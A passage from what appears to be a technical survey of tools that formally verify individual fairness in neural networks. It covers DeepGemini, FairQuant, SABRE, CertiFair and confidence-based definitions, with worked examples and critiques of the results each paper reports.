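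DeepGemini keeps a queue of regions that at first contains only the whole domain, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the region at the front of the queue and ask Marabou whether the two copies can disagree there.
2. If they cannot, add the region to the list of fair regions.
3. If they can, save the counterexample.
4. If they can, or if Marabou gives no answer, halve the range of one unprotected attribute and put both halves at the back of the queue.

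The process stops when time runs out or the fair regions cover the whole domain. Xie and colleagues call it counterexample-guided fairness analysis, after the refinement loop described earlier. Here, however, every counterexample is a real violation rather than a false alarm. The tool divides the region to separate people who are treated fairly from those who are not.

Xie and colleagues tried several ways to pick the attribute to halve. They picked either a random attribute, the one with the most influence on the output, or the one with the most influence on the hidden neuron that contributes most to the decision. They also tried mixtures of random and guided choices. No method was best on every test, but random choice was best on some. They advise users to try random choice first because it has no settings to adjust.

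The fairness score is the total size of the fair regions divided by the size of the domain. It is a lower bound on the share of inputs the network treats fairly, and it can only rise as the analysis continues, so a user may stop at any time.

DeepGemini has no verdict for a region where everyone is treated unfairly, so it keeps dividing the region. In the hiring network, one such region covers applicants with a score of 1 and up to three years of experience. DeepGemini would find a counterexample there, halve the region, find another in each half, and continue down to single pairs. If experience were real-valued, the algorithm would never finish. Kim and colleagues avoid this by giving wholly unfair regions their own verdict.

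### DeepGemini's results

Xie and colleagues used the fair and biased training data from the Libra experiments. They asked whether networks trained on German Credit data discriminate by age among people who have a house, and whether those trained on Compas data discriminate by race among women under 25. Each row of the table covers ten networks trained on biased data and ten trained on fair data.

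| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Certified, biased data | Average time | Certified, fair data | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 40 | 3 of 10 | 0.42 s | 7 of 10 | 0.64 s |
| German Credit | 80 | 1 of 10 | 0.34 s | 7 of 10 | 2.54 s |
| German Credit | 120 | 0 of 10 | 1.23 s | 5 of 10 | 14.65 s |
| Compas | 40 | 2 of 10 | 1.91 s | 9 of 10 | 0.16 s |
| Compas | 80 | 0 of 10 | 37.0 s | 7 of 10 | 69.68 s |
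| Compas | 120 | 0 of 10 | 225.96 s | 8 of 10 | 213.34 s |

DeepGemini reached a verdict on all 120 networks. It certified 43 of the 60 trained on fair data and six of the 60 trained on biased data, and found a counterexample in each of the others. The 49 certificates are complete for the groups in question, whereas Fairify produced no complete certificate for any of its 25 networks. The training data probably explains much of the difference, since Biswas and Rajan's networks mostly came from Kaggle, where nobody had removed the link between protected attributes and outcomes from the data. On the Compas networks, verification time grew steeply with size. Tripling the number of neurons increased it from 0.16 seconds to more than three minutes for networks trained on fair data.

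Xie and colleagues compared DeepGemini with Libra by computing fairness scores for race over the whole domain of Compas networks with 50 to 250 hidden neurons. They trained four networks of each size and gave each tool 30 minutes. DeepGemini's average score was 51.48% when it mixed random splits with splits on the most influential attribute, while Libra's was 26.79%. They found that Libra spent most of its time on the forward pass and often did not reach the backward analysis.

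This is good evidence that DeepGemini certifies more in half an hour than Libra does with its default settings, which allow at most four unstable neurons and no side shorter than 0.25. Mazzucato and Urban showed that raising the first limit or lowering the second can greatly increase Libra's coverage, though it usually takes longer. DeepGemini's scores also varied irregularly with network size, from about 70% at 75 neurons to 31% at 150 and 50% at 250, and averages over four networks are not very reliable.

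Both tools report lower bounds on how much of the domain is fair, so the comparison doesn't show how fair the networks are. The uncertified half may be unfair or may only need more time to certify. Kim and colleagues object that DeepGemini's solver makes it computationally demanding and that it was tested only on networks with up to about 250 hidden neurons. Ma and colleagues also describe its scalability as limited.

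### Counterexamples, certificates and scores

Both tools give the user pairs of people who demonstrate a violation. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer from an earlier interview study who said that a hundred examples of a problem would make it easier to persuade colleagues to fix it. Fairify returns a pair for each violating region, so it supplies 195 pairs for GC3, spread over nearly the whole domain. DeepGemini also returns a pair for each violating region it checks, but its regions overlap because it checks a region and then both of its halves.

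Fairify's partial certificates are made up of boxes whose size is fixed in advance, so a developer can read them as a map of where the network is fair. For BM6, Fairify certified 354 of 510 boxes, and a developer can look in the remaining boxes for missing or biased training data. DeepGemini can certify a large region with one solver call if the region contains no violation, and it makes small boxes only near violations or where the solver fails. Fairify would have to certify the same region box by box, though each call would involve a smaller network. Fairify can also check ε-fairness, which DeepGemini can't do because of its shared inputs.

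Neither paper compares the two tools, and the papers' main percentages measure different things. Fairify's coverage of GC3 is 100% because it reaches a verdict on every region, but it certifies only six of the 201 regions. If the regions are equally large, a fairness score based on them would be about 3%.

Xie and colleagues suggest that a bank could require a fairness score above 95% before using a network for credit decisions. GC4 would score 99% by the same calculation and pass, even though Fairify has proved that it discriminates.

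## FairQuant: measuring the share of inputs proved fair

FairQuant, built by Kim and colleagues, replaces DeepGemini's solver calls with bounds and adds a separate verdict for regions that are wholly unfair. It reports the shares of the input domain that it has certified, falsified and left undecided.

### The algorithm

FairQuant starts with the whole domain as its only region. It repeats four steps until no regions are left or time runs out:

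1. Take a region and bound the network's output twice with symbolic intervals, once with the protected attribute set to 0 and once with it set to 1. The other attributes keep the region's ranges in both passes.
2. Compare the two output ranges with the decision threshold and give a verdict.
3. If the verdict is "undecided", halve the range of one unprotected attribute and add both halves to the list of regions.
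4. Update the three rates.

Write [l, u] for the first group's output range and [l′, u′] for the second group's, and let the threshold be zero. The verdicts are:

| Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| l > 0 and l′ > 0, or u < 0 and u′ < 0 | certified |
| l > 0 and u′ < 0, or u < 0 and l′ > 0 | falsified |
| anything else | undecided |

FairQuant therefore certifies a region only if everyone in it gets the same decision, which is also the test in Libra's forward pass. It falsifies a region only if everyone in one protected group gets one decision and everyone in the other group gets the opposite decision, so that changing any person's protected attribute would change their decision.

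A protected attribute needs one pass for each of its values, so one with 70 values would need 70 passes. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues reduced age to two groups and race to white and non-white.

FairQuant chooses which attribute to halve using the same gradient-times-range rule as ReluVal. Because a neuron may be stable for one group and unstable for the other, it computes the gradients separately for the two groups and then averages them. For activation functions other than ReLU, it can use rough gradients, since the choice of attribute doesn't affect soundness.

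Two limits keep the process short. The depth of a region is the number of halvings that produced it. Starting at depth 15, FairQuant samples up to ten random people from each undecided region and runs the network on them and their counterparts. If any pair gets different decisions, it records a counterexample and stops dividing the region. At depth 20, it stops dividing even if it has found no counterexample. Either way, the whole region counts as undecided, even if most of the people in it are treated fairly.

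### The hiring network, step by step

The hiring network from the first section is undecided over its whole domain, because both groups' output ranges contain zero. FairQuant therefore has to split the domain.

For both groups, the output changes by at most 0.6 per point of interview score and 0.24 per year of experience in the direction FairQuant uses. FairQuant multiplies each bound by the width of that input's range, which gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience. It splits the score because that product is larger. Kim and colleagues divide the five scores into 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, then divide the lower part again. The table shows the bounds at each step, with experience always between zero and five years.

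| Scores | Women's output | Men's output | Verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | −0.2 to 2.64 | −0.8 to 2.368 | undecided | 30 |
| 4 to 5 | 1.49 to 2.65 | 1.0 to 2.36 | certified | 12 |
| 1 to 3 | −0.2 to 1.65 | −0.8 to 1.2 | undecided | 18 |
| 3 | 1.0 to 1.62 | 0.4 to 1.2 | certified | 6 |
| 1 to 2 | −0.2 to 1.13 | −0.8 to 0.6 | undecided | 12 |

The first split certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%, and the second certifies another six, or 20%. The certified rate is now 60%, the falsified rate is zero and the undecided rate is 40%.

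Full enumeration gives 24 fair pairs and six unfair ones. All six unfair pairs are among the 12 that FairQuant has left undecided at this point, so the other six undecided pairs are fair.

If FairQuant continued down to single pairs, it would certify all 24 fair pairs but falsify only five of the six unfair ones. In the remaining pair, with a score of 1 and no experience, the man's output is exactly zero, so he fails. But the printed rule for falsifying a region requires an upper bound below zero, so the pair would stay undecided. Allowing an upper bound of exactly zero would fix this without affecting soundness.

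### Why the rates are lower bounds

The regions that FairQuant certifies don't overlap, and its bounds are over-approximations, so everyone in a certified region really is treated fairly. The total size of these regions can't exceed the size of the fair part of the domain. The same argument applies to falsified regions. If F is the true share of fair inputs,

certified rate ≤ F ≤ 1 − falsified rate.

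After two splits of the hiring network, this puts F between 60% and 100%, and the true value is 80%. The undecided rate is the gap between the two limits. Further splitting can only narrow the gap, so a user who stops early still has a correct result.

The guarantee depends on how the tool measures size. In the hiring example, Kim and colleagues count people, but their formula for a region's size multiplies the widths of its ranges. Scores from 4 to 5 have a width of 1 out of 4, so the formula would give 25% for the first certified region instead of 40%. A region with the single score 3 has zero width, so the second certificate would add nothing.

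The formula makes sense for real-valued attributes. If score and experience could take any value in their ranges, the unfair part of the hiring domain would cover 15.6% of its area, but 20% of the whole-number pairs are unfair. A certified rate based on widths could therefore reach 84.4%, although only 80% of the pairs are fair. Kim and colleagues' theorem holds for people only if the tool counts them instead of using widths. Even then, the rate gives every combination of attributes equal weight, however rare it is in the real population.

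### Results on 32 networks

Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on the 25 networks from Biswas and Rajan's collection and on seven that they trained on Compas data, with 24 to 10,000 hidden neurons. They used age as the protected attribute for Bank Marketing and German Credit, gender for Adult Census and race for Compas. They gave Fairify and FairQuant 30 minutes per network on a computer with two processors and 4 GB of memory.

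FairQuant finished on all 32 networks and took less than two minutes on 29 of them. It found counterexamples in every network, so none is individually fair over its whole domain. Fairify found counterexamples in 20 of them. The table shows nine of the networks.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | Falsified by FairQuant | Counterexamples found by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
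|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM6 | 16 | 18 | 69.41% | 96.44% | 0% | 1,426 | 0.44 s |
| BM4 | 16 | 300 | 3.72% | 87.03% | 0% | 5,135 | 71 s |
| GC3 | 20 | 9 | 2.98% | 58.44% | 0% | 25,963 | 6.8 s |
| GC5 | 20 | 124 | 0% | 99.80% | 0% | 9 | 1.2 s |
| AC1 | 13 | 24 | 0.03% | 90.68% | 0% | 6,151 | 3.2 s |
| AC6 | 13 | 24 | 0.01% | 58.82% | 0% | 31,593 | 10 s |
| AC5 | 13 | 128 | 0% | 19.12% | 0% | 71,012 | 4 min |
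| compas-1 | 6 | 24 | 80.00% | 97.27% | 2.72% | 17 | 0.01 s |
| compas-7 | 6 | 10,000 | 0% | 97.59% | 2.40% | 15 | 101 s |

GC3 shows why adaptive splitting helps. Fairify reached a verdict on 200 of its 201 fixed regions in this run, but 194 of them contained a counterexample, so it could certify only six. FairQuant certified more than half of the domain, so many of Fairify's violating regions must be largely fair. Fairify can't show this because it stops analyzing a region as soon as it finds one violation.

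The comparison exaggerates the difference for Adult Census, where Fairify's grid was so fine that it didn't reach most regions. Larger regions might have given Fairify a higher rate. Kim and colleagues also didn't compare FairQuant with DeepGemini, the earlier tool with the most similar purpose.

The falsified rate is zero for all 25 networks from Biswas and Rajan's collection, although FairQuant found tens of thousands of counterexamples in some of them. A counterexample is one unfair pair, but a region counts as falsified only if FairQuant's bounds prove that every pair in it is unfair. In GC3's domain of 435 trillion individuals, a region at depth 15 contains about 13 billion. Once FairQuant finds an unfair pair in such a region, it stops and leaves all 13 billion undecided. A falsified rate of zero therefore doesn't mean that unfair treatment is rare.

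The number of counterexamples is also a poor measure of unfairness. FairQuant records at most one per region, so the count is the number of regions it stopped analyzing after finding a violation.

### Why Compas was so much easier

FairQuant certified almost 98% of the domain for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons but only 19% for AC5, which has 128, so network size doesn't explain the difference.

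The number of inputs is a more likely cause. Twenty halvings allow four cuts to each of the five unprotected attributes in Compas, but only one or two to most of the 12 in Adult Census and only one to most of the 19 in German Credit. Fewer cuts leave wider ranges, which make more neurons unstable and the bounds looser. DeepGemini's average fairness score on Compas was about 51% after 30 minutes in the experiments with Libra and DeepGemini, which encoded the dataset with 19 inputs rather than six, though the networks were also different.

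The published rates suggest an even simpler explanation, which is that the Compas domain is tiny. For each of the seven networks, the falsified rate equals the number of counterexamples divided by 624, as in 17/624 (2.72%) and 15/624 (2.40%). The same holds for Fairify on compas-1, where Kim and colleagues report two counterexamples and a falsified rate of 0.32%. The domain therefore appears to contain just 624 combinations of unprotected attributes. One attribute with 39 values and four with two values each would give this number. Those sizes would also explain why Fairify's grid had 20 regions when its maximum range was two.

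If so, about ten halvings are enough to isolate single individuals, and FairQuant never reaches depth 15, where it would start leaving regions undecided. Bounds for a single individual are exact, however large the network is. This explains why the undecided rate is zero for all seven Compas networks.

Testing every combination would take only 1,248 runs of the network, two for each pair. Even for compas-7 this should take only seconds, while FairQuant took 101. The Compas results show that FairQuant can compute bounds for large networks, but they don't show that it can verify a large network on a domain too big to enumerate. The largest network Kim and colleagues tested on such a domain was BM4, with 300 hidden neurons.

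The number of inputs doesn't explain all the other results either. Bank Marketing has more inputs than Adult Census, but its networks had a median certified rate of 94%, compared with 63% for the Adult Census networks. AC1 and AC6 have the same inputs, training dataset and number of hidden neurons, but their certified rates were 91% and 59%.

Some networks are easy to certify because they give nearly everyone the same decision. GC4 and GC5 are 70.67% and 69.33% accurate. Since 70% of the customers in German Credit are good credit risks, a network that approved everyone would be about as accurate. It would also be individually fair, but useless for assessing credit risk. FairQuant certified more than 99.6% of the domain for both GC4 and GC5, compared with between 33% and 58% for the other three German Credit networks.

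### How much of the undecided share is unfair

A large undecided rate may come from real violations, from loose bounds or from the rule that stops FairQuant at the first violation it samples. Later work on repairing unfair networks helps distinguish these causes. Ma and colleagues ran networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies on 100,000 random inputs each and checked, for every input, whether changing the protected attribute changed the decision.

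On Compas, with race as the protected attribute, they found 2.73% of inputs unfair. FairQuant's falsified rate for compas-1 is 2.72%, and none of the other six networks matches as closely.

Their Adult Census and German Credit networks have the same accuracy as AC1 and GC1, so they are probably the same networks. The table compares the two sets of results on that assumption.

| Network | Protected attribute | Certified by FairQuant | Undecided | Unfair in the random sample |
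|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | gender | 90.68% | 9.31% | 0.65% |
| GC1 | age | 32.67% | 67.33% | 8.77% |

GC1 treats about 91% of inputs fairly, but FairQuant proved this for only a third of them, so most of the undecided inputs are fair.

FairQuant used less than ten seconds of its 30 minutes on GC1, so time was not the obstacle. Kim and colleagues chose the same two depth limits for every network and correctly say that higher limits would improve the rates. But each additional level can double the number of regions, so the rates may improve slowly.

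Random sampling can estimate how much of the domain is unfair more accurately than FairQuant and with less computation. With 100,000 samples, an estimate of 0.65% has a margin of error of about 0.05 percentage points. FairQuant's certified regions are a better reason to use it than its certified rate, because each region is a box in which FairQuant has proved that nobody's decision depends on the protected attribute. Sampling can't provide such a proof for any particular group of people.

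### Later work on measuring fairness

Kim and colleagues presented FairQuant at a software engineering conference in April 2025. Several later projects use verification to change networks rather than measure them. Zhang and Sun point out that verifying a network doesn't make it fairer, and train networks to be certifiably fair instead. In *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues combine a verifier with a repair method in a tool called FaVeR.

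*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) extends the measurement to tree ensembles. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which tests a series of conditions, such as whether income is below 300. Zhao and colleagues wrote CegarQuant, a general version of the method behind DeepGemini and FairQuant. It is closer to DeepGemini than to FairQuant, because it uses a solver and has no verdict for wholly unfair regions.

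Zhao and colleagues tested CegarQuant on 25 problems with a limit of ten minutes each. Ten were individual fairness problems of the kind FairQuant handles, and the other 15 also allowed small differences in the unprotected attributes. When CegarQuant split regions at random, it finished five of the ten and none of the 15. When it split them at the thresholds used in the trees, it finished nine of the ten but still none of the 15. The certified rate rose quickly at first and then slowed, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the regions getting smaller, so that each certificate added less to the rate.

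Their own method, BoxQTE, finished all 25 problems in an average of 131 seconds. The thresholds in a tree ensemble divide the input space into boxes, and the ensemble gives the same output throughout each box. BoxQTE uses a solver to find pairs of boxes that have different decisions and contain matching people, then computes from these pairs exactly which inputs are unfair. If it runs out of time, it reports lower and upper limits on the fair share. The method doesn't carry over to ReLU networks, because their output usually varies within a region and their decision boundaries can run at an angle to the attributes.

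BoxQTE proved the whole model fair in less than 0.1 seconds for three of the ten individual fairness problems: race and gender in Adult Census, and gender in a dataset of law students. This is probably because none of the trees in those models splits on the protected attribute. On Bank Marketing, however, 8.2% of inputs were unfair by age.

FairQuant gives a lower bound on the fair share, and its falsified rate also gives an upper bound. Zhao and colleagues describe both FairQuant and DeepGemini as giving only lower bounds. When FairQuant's falsified rate is zero, as it was for 25 of the 32 networks, the upper bound is 100% and therefore uninformative.

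### Using a robustness verifier

Kim and colleagues also ran the robustness verifier α,β-CROWN on two merged copies of a network, one for men and one for women. It found counterexamples within seconds and then stopped. They conclude that the verifier is not effective at certifying individual fairness.

The test doesn't really support this conclusion. FairQuant found violations in all 32 networks, so no sound verifier could have certified any of them over the whole domain. α,β-CROWN gave the right answer quickly, but it lacked a procedure for dividing the domain and adding up the fair parts. DeepGemini adds such a procedure to the solver Marabou, and one could do the same with α,β-CROWN. Fukuda and colleagues have since developed a branch-and-bound verifier specifically for properties that compare several runs of a network.

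A merged network also keeps the information that the two people being compared have the same score and experience. FairQuant discards this information because it bounds the women's and men's outputs in separate passes. Suppose the hiring network used the women's formula for everyone. It would be fair, but both passes would return −0.2 to 2.64 for the whole domain, so the verdict would be "undecided". FairQuant would have to keep splitting along the boundary between passing and failing, even though the two outputs are equal for every pair.

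## Bounding the difference between two runs of the network

A verifier that bounds the two runs separately, as FairQuant does, can lose a lot of precision, as the first hidden neuron of the hiring network shows. Over the whole domain, the neuron's weighted sum lies between 2 and 16 for women and between 2.5 and 16.5 for men. From these ranges alone, the man's value minus the woman's could be anything from −13.5 to 14.5. But when the man and woman have the same score and experience, the difference is always exactly 0.5, the weight on gender.

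Tightening the bounds on each run can still leave a loose bound on their difference. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two identical copies of a small network receive the same input, so their outputs are always equal. The network has one unstable neuron, for which a zonotope analysis adds an error term in each copy. The analysis treats these terms as independent, so subtracting one output from the other gives a range of −1 to 1. An analysis that tracks the difference from layer to layer gives exactly zero.

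### Difference variables

To track how the two runs differ, a verifier stores the difference between each neuron's values alongside the values themselves. If z and z′ are the neuron's weighted sums in the two runs and h and h′ are its outputs after the ReLU, the difference variables are Δz = z − z′ and Δh = h − h′. In a fairness query, the input differences are known from the start. They are zero for every unprotected attribute, and 1 for gender if the first person is a man and the second a woman.

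A linear layer adds the same biases in both runs, so they cancel when we subtract one run from the other. This leaves Δz = WΔh, where W is the layer's weight matrix and Δh is the difference between the previous layer's outputs in the two runs.

At a ReLU, raising the weighted sum by some amount raises the output by at least zero and at most that amount. Δh therefore always lies between 0 and Δz. If the sign of Δz is known, this already gives two linear bounds. If Δz can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, Fukuda and colleagues use the relaxation

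l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

The possible combinations of Δz and Δh form two triangles that touch at the origin, and these two lines enclose both. The lines are loosest at Δz = 0, where Δh must be zero. With l = −1 and u = 1, they allow any Δh from −0.5 to 0.5 there.

For the hiring network, each difference is the man's value minus the woman's. The first neuron is always on, so its difference stays at 0.5. The second neuron's weighted sums differ by 0.7, so its outputs differ by 0 to 0.7. The difference in the final output is 0.2 × 0.5 minus the second neuron's difference, so it lies between −0.6 and 0.1, and both extremes occur. Subtracting the women's output range from the men's would give a wider range, −3.44 to 2.568.

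Fairness depends on the sign of each output, so these bounds do not show whether the network is fair. But they narrow the search, since a violation is possible only if the woman's output is between −0.1 and 0.6. If the network used the women's formula for everyone, every difference would be zero, and a single pass would prove it fair without FairQuant's repeated splitting.

### RaVeN and SABRE

RaVeN, which Banerjee, Xu and Singh introduced in 2024, passes bounds on the differences through the network one layer at a time. It also bounds both runs separately and uses those bounds to tighten the differences. Fukuda and colleagues list the cases, including these:

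| Neuron in the first run | Neuron in the second run | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| always off | always off | 0 |
| always on | always on | Δz |
| always on | always off | z |
| always off | always on | −z′ |
| unstable | always off | within the bounds on h |

If the neuron is unstable in both runs, RaVeN can use the relaxation above.

Fukuda and colleagues built SABRE, published in August 2026, to refine these bounds. When RaVeN's result is inconclusive, SABRE picks one neuron and considers two cases, Δz ≥ 0 and Δz ≤ 0. Each case leaves only one of the two triangles, and linear bounds describe that triangle exactly. SABRE adds the assumption to a linear program covering both runs and their differences, then solves it again. It chooses the neuron by estimating how much each split would tighten the bound on the final output. In the paper's small example, splitting on whether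 a neuron is on or off narrows the bounds on the output difference to −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the sign of the neuron's difference narrows them to −0.067 and 0.15.

The experiments tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. The task in each problem is to determine whether one output can change by more than δ when no input changes by more than ε. The experiments compared SABRE with RaVeN alone, with two methods that split on whether a neuron is on or off, and with a version of SABRE that picks differences at random. One of the neuron-splitting methods takes the differences into account when it chooses a neuron. Every splitting method starts from RaVeN's analysis, so the last four columns count only problems that RaVeN had failed to solve.

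| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | Neuron splits | Neuron splits chosen using differences | Random difference splits | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 230 | 42 | 12 | 9 | 44 | 67 |
| MNIST (digits), fully connected | 156 | 31 | 23 | 27 | 44 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 158 | 10 | 28 | 31 | 8 | 23 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 117 | 9 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 33 |
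| Total | 817 | 115 | 93 | 98 | 116 | 204 |

SABRE solved about twice as many additional problems as either neuron-splitting method. Even so, RaVeN and SABRE together solved only 319 of the 817.

CIFAR-10 was the exception. With the smallest tolerance, 1/256 of the pixel range, SABRE solved five problems and each neuron-splitting method solved 16. With a tolerance of 3/256, SABRE solved eight and the others solved four each. Fukuda and colleagues conclude that sign splits help less when the differences are small, and note that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable neurons than the other image networks.

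SABRE is sound but incomplete. Even when it has fixed the sign of every difference, Δh can still be anywhere between 0 and Δz. The exact value depends on whether the neuron is on in each run, and SABRE never splits on that. Fukuda and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of split in future work.

The 817 problems all test global robustness, in which every input may change slightly, and none tests fairness. In the image problems, both inputs must also lie in a small box around a single image, so those proofs cover far less of the input space than a fairness proof would. In a fairness query with a binary protected attribute and matching unprotected attributes, unlike in these problems, every difference entering the first hidden layer's ReLUs is a known constant, so SABRE could split only in later layers. It is unclear whether it would have the same advantage there.

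The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues also concerns global robustness. Their tool, TwoSafe, tracks differences with zonotopes. For an input between 0 and 1 that may change by up to 0.1 between the runs, TwoSafe writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₂ and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₃,

where each εᵢ ranges from −1 to 1. The shared term moves both inputs together, and the separate terms let them drift apart by at most 0.1. This describes exactly the pairs that the query allows. TwoSafe handles networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons, whereas the group's earlier method from 2024 handled 15.

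### Fairness as a limit on the difference

The property in SABRE's tests has the same form as a definition of fairness that John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha used in 2020. A network f is ε-δ-individually fair if

d(x, x′) ≤ ε implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ, for all x and x′.

Here f(x) is the predicted probability, and d is a similarity metric, which measures how different two people are for the task. A simple metric ignores the protected attributes and takes the largest difference in any other attribute. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) describes the verifier from the 2020 paper as sound but incomplete, and limited to linear classifiers and some kernel classifiers.

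In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022), Benussi, Patane and colleagues extended this definition to neural networks. They derive one of their metrics from data by training a model to predict the protected attribute from the other attributes, then ignoring differences along the directions that this model relies on. If postcode predicted race, for example, two people in different postcodes could count as similar. Plain individual fairness does not ignore such differences, so a network can use postcode freely.

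Benussi and colleagues search for the pair of similar inputs whose outputs differ most. They express this as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables select which linear piece of an activation function applies. ReLU consists of two linear pieces, so its encoding is exact. They bound the final sigmoid above and below with piecewise-linear curves, and with 32 grid points the error is about 0.00001. Unlike Fairify, they can't leave out the sigmoid, because the same difference in raw outputs can mean a large or small difference in probability, depending on the values of those outputs.

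The solver returns δ*, an upper bound on the largest difference, so the network is ε-δ fair for any δ ≥ δ*. If the solver stops early, its latest upper bound is still valid.

Benussi and colleagues gave the solver three minutes per problem. They tested networks with one to four hidden layers of 8 to 64 neurons on four datasets, including Adult Census and German Credit. They had removed the protected attributes before training, so these networks were already individually fair in the plain sense, and δ* here measures how strongly the output depends on the remaining attributes. At ε = 0.25, δ* was above 0.5 for every network. Because δ* is only an upper bound, these values don't prove Benussi and colleagues' conclusion that similar people would get different decisions. A low value doesn't guarantee equal decisions either, since probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 are close but fall on opposite sides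 of the usual threshold.

The program was also used during training to penalise large differences. For an Adult Census network with 100 hidden neurons, this gave a δ* of 0.0007 at ε = 0.2, compared with 0.042 for the same architecture trained with an earlier method called SenSR. Training took nine hours, whereas SenSR trained smaller networks on the same data in about 20 seconds.

### CertiFair

In CertiFair, Khedr and Shoukry require similar people to get the same class, and they set a separate tolerance for each attribute, as in Biswas and Rajan's ε-fairness. CertiFair joins two copies of the network and passes them to the verifier PeregriNN, which starts with triangle relaxations and refines them until it finds a proof or a real counterexample. CertiFair is therefore complete as well as sound. It creates one region for each combination of categorical attributes and reports the share of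 regions without a violation.

The table gives results for networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, or 30 for German Credit. "Equal" means two people's numerical attributes must match, and "close" means they may differ slightly. Fair training adds a penalty based on an upper bound on the difference between the two copies' outputs.

| Dataset | Numerical attributes | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, fair training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training |
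|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census | equal | 1.8% | 97.9% | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| Adult Census | close | 6.4% | 100% | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| German Credit | equal | 14.8% | 92.6% | 75.3% | 72.7% |
| German Credit | close | 8.6% | 95.1% | 75.3% | 73.0% |
| Compas | equal | 47.2% | 100% | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| Compas | close | 47.2% | 100% | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| Law School | equal | 34.2% | 70.1% | 87.6% | 84.9% |
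| Law School | close | 6.9% | 51.9% | 87.6% | 79.9% |

The certified share for the ordinary Adult Census network rises from 1.8% to 6.4% when close attributes are allowed. This looks inconsistent, because allowing them makes the condition stricter and so should not raise the share. The two tests must have differed in some other way, such as the protected attribute.

The penalty is also broader than the definition of fairness. As printed, its upper bound covers all pairs of people, including very different ones, so it could reach zero only if the network gave everyone the same output. Khedr and Shoukry report the share of positive predictions to show that their networks are not trivial. That share changed by only a few percentage points for most datasets, but it fell from 21.5% to 9.1% for Law School with close attributes.

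They also compared this global check with a local one that covers only the neighbourhoods of training examples. In one Adult Census test, every neighbourhood passed the local check, but only 57% of the regions passed the global one.

### The decision boundary

A certificate that treats people with close numerical attributes as similar can rule out any use of those attributes, as the first section showed for age. This applies to every continuous attribute, however small its tolerance, because some pair of people on opposite sides of the decision boundary is always close enough to count as similar.

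In a region that CertiFair has certified with a tolerance, the decision therefore can't depend on any continuous attribute. The Adult Census network with a 100% certificate must base its decisions only on categorical attributes such as occupation. It was still 82.3% accurate, compared with about 76% for a model that predicts a low income for everyone. Athavale and colleagues (2024) describe this inability to use continuous attributes as a strong limitation of both CertiFair and Fairify's ε-fairness.

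The ε-δ definition avoids the contradiction because a probability can change gradually. But the limits on small steps add up, so if a change of one tenth of the age range can move the probability by at most 0.01, age alone can move it by at most 0.1.

Athavale and colleagues instead require agreement only where the network is confident. A network's confidence in a decision is the highest probability it gives to any class. For a threshold κ, they require that

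if x and x′ are similar and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

For fairness, "similar" means that the protected attributes differ and the other attributes are within their tolerances.

Athavale and colleagues use the solver Marabou, which can't handle the softmax function that turns outputs into probabilities, so they replace softmax with a piecewise-linear approximation. The error is negligible with two classes, but with three the approximate confidence can be too low by about 0.17. To certify a threshold, they therefore run the check at a value 0.17 lower.

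The German Credit network passed for both gender and age at κ = 0.5, in about ten seconds each. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so these certificates cover everyone except exact ties. The Compas network has three classes and did worse. For gender, it had counterexamples at every threshold. For ethnicity, it put one pair of people in different classes even though its confidence was 96.9%. It passed for ethnicity only at κ = 0.999, after almost three hours. Between 0.969 and 0.999, the result is undecided.

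### What a confidence threshold leaves out

This definition can fail to protect the people a network treats unfairly. Suppose a sigmoid turns the hiring network's output into a probability. In the six pairs where gender changes the decision, the network's confidence never exceeds 64% for either person. In each of the other 24 pairs, it exceeds 65% for at least one person. With a threshold of 65%, the definition would exclude only those six pairs, so the network would pass.

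The problem does not depend on the particular numbers in this example. If a protected attribute shifts the output only slightly, it can change decisions only near the boundary, where confidence is low. Borderline applicants are therefore most likely to gain or lose from such a shift, but a confidence threshold excludes them first.

The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues weakens the condition further by counting a disagreement as a violation only if the network is confident about both inputs. Applied to fairness, an 80% confidence threshold would allow a network to approve a woman with 95% confidence and reject a matching man with 60% confidence. Athavale and colleagues argue that an operator could reject low-confidence predictions or send them to a person for review. This is reasonable if the operator does so, but the proof doesn't cover the reviewer's decisions or any low-confidence predictions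 the operator uses anyway.

Confidence can also change while decisions stay the same. Dividing the hiring network's output by ten changes no decisions but lowers its highest confidence from 93% to 56%. The network would then pass at a confidence threshold of 65%, but the certificate would cover no one. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that low-confidence networks pass vacuously, but reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway and that other research addresses the mismatch between accuracy and confidence.

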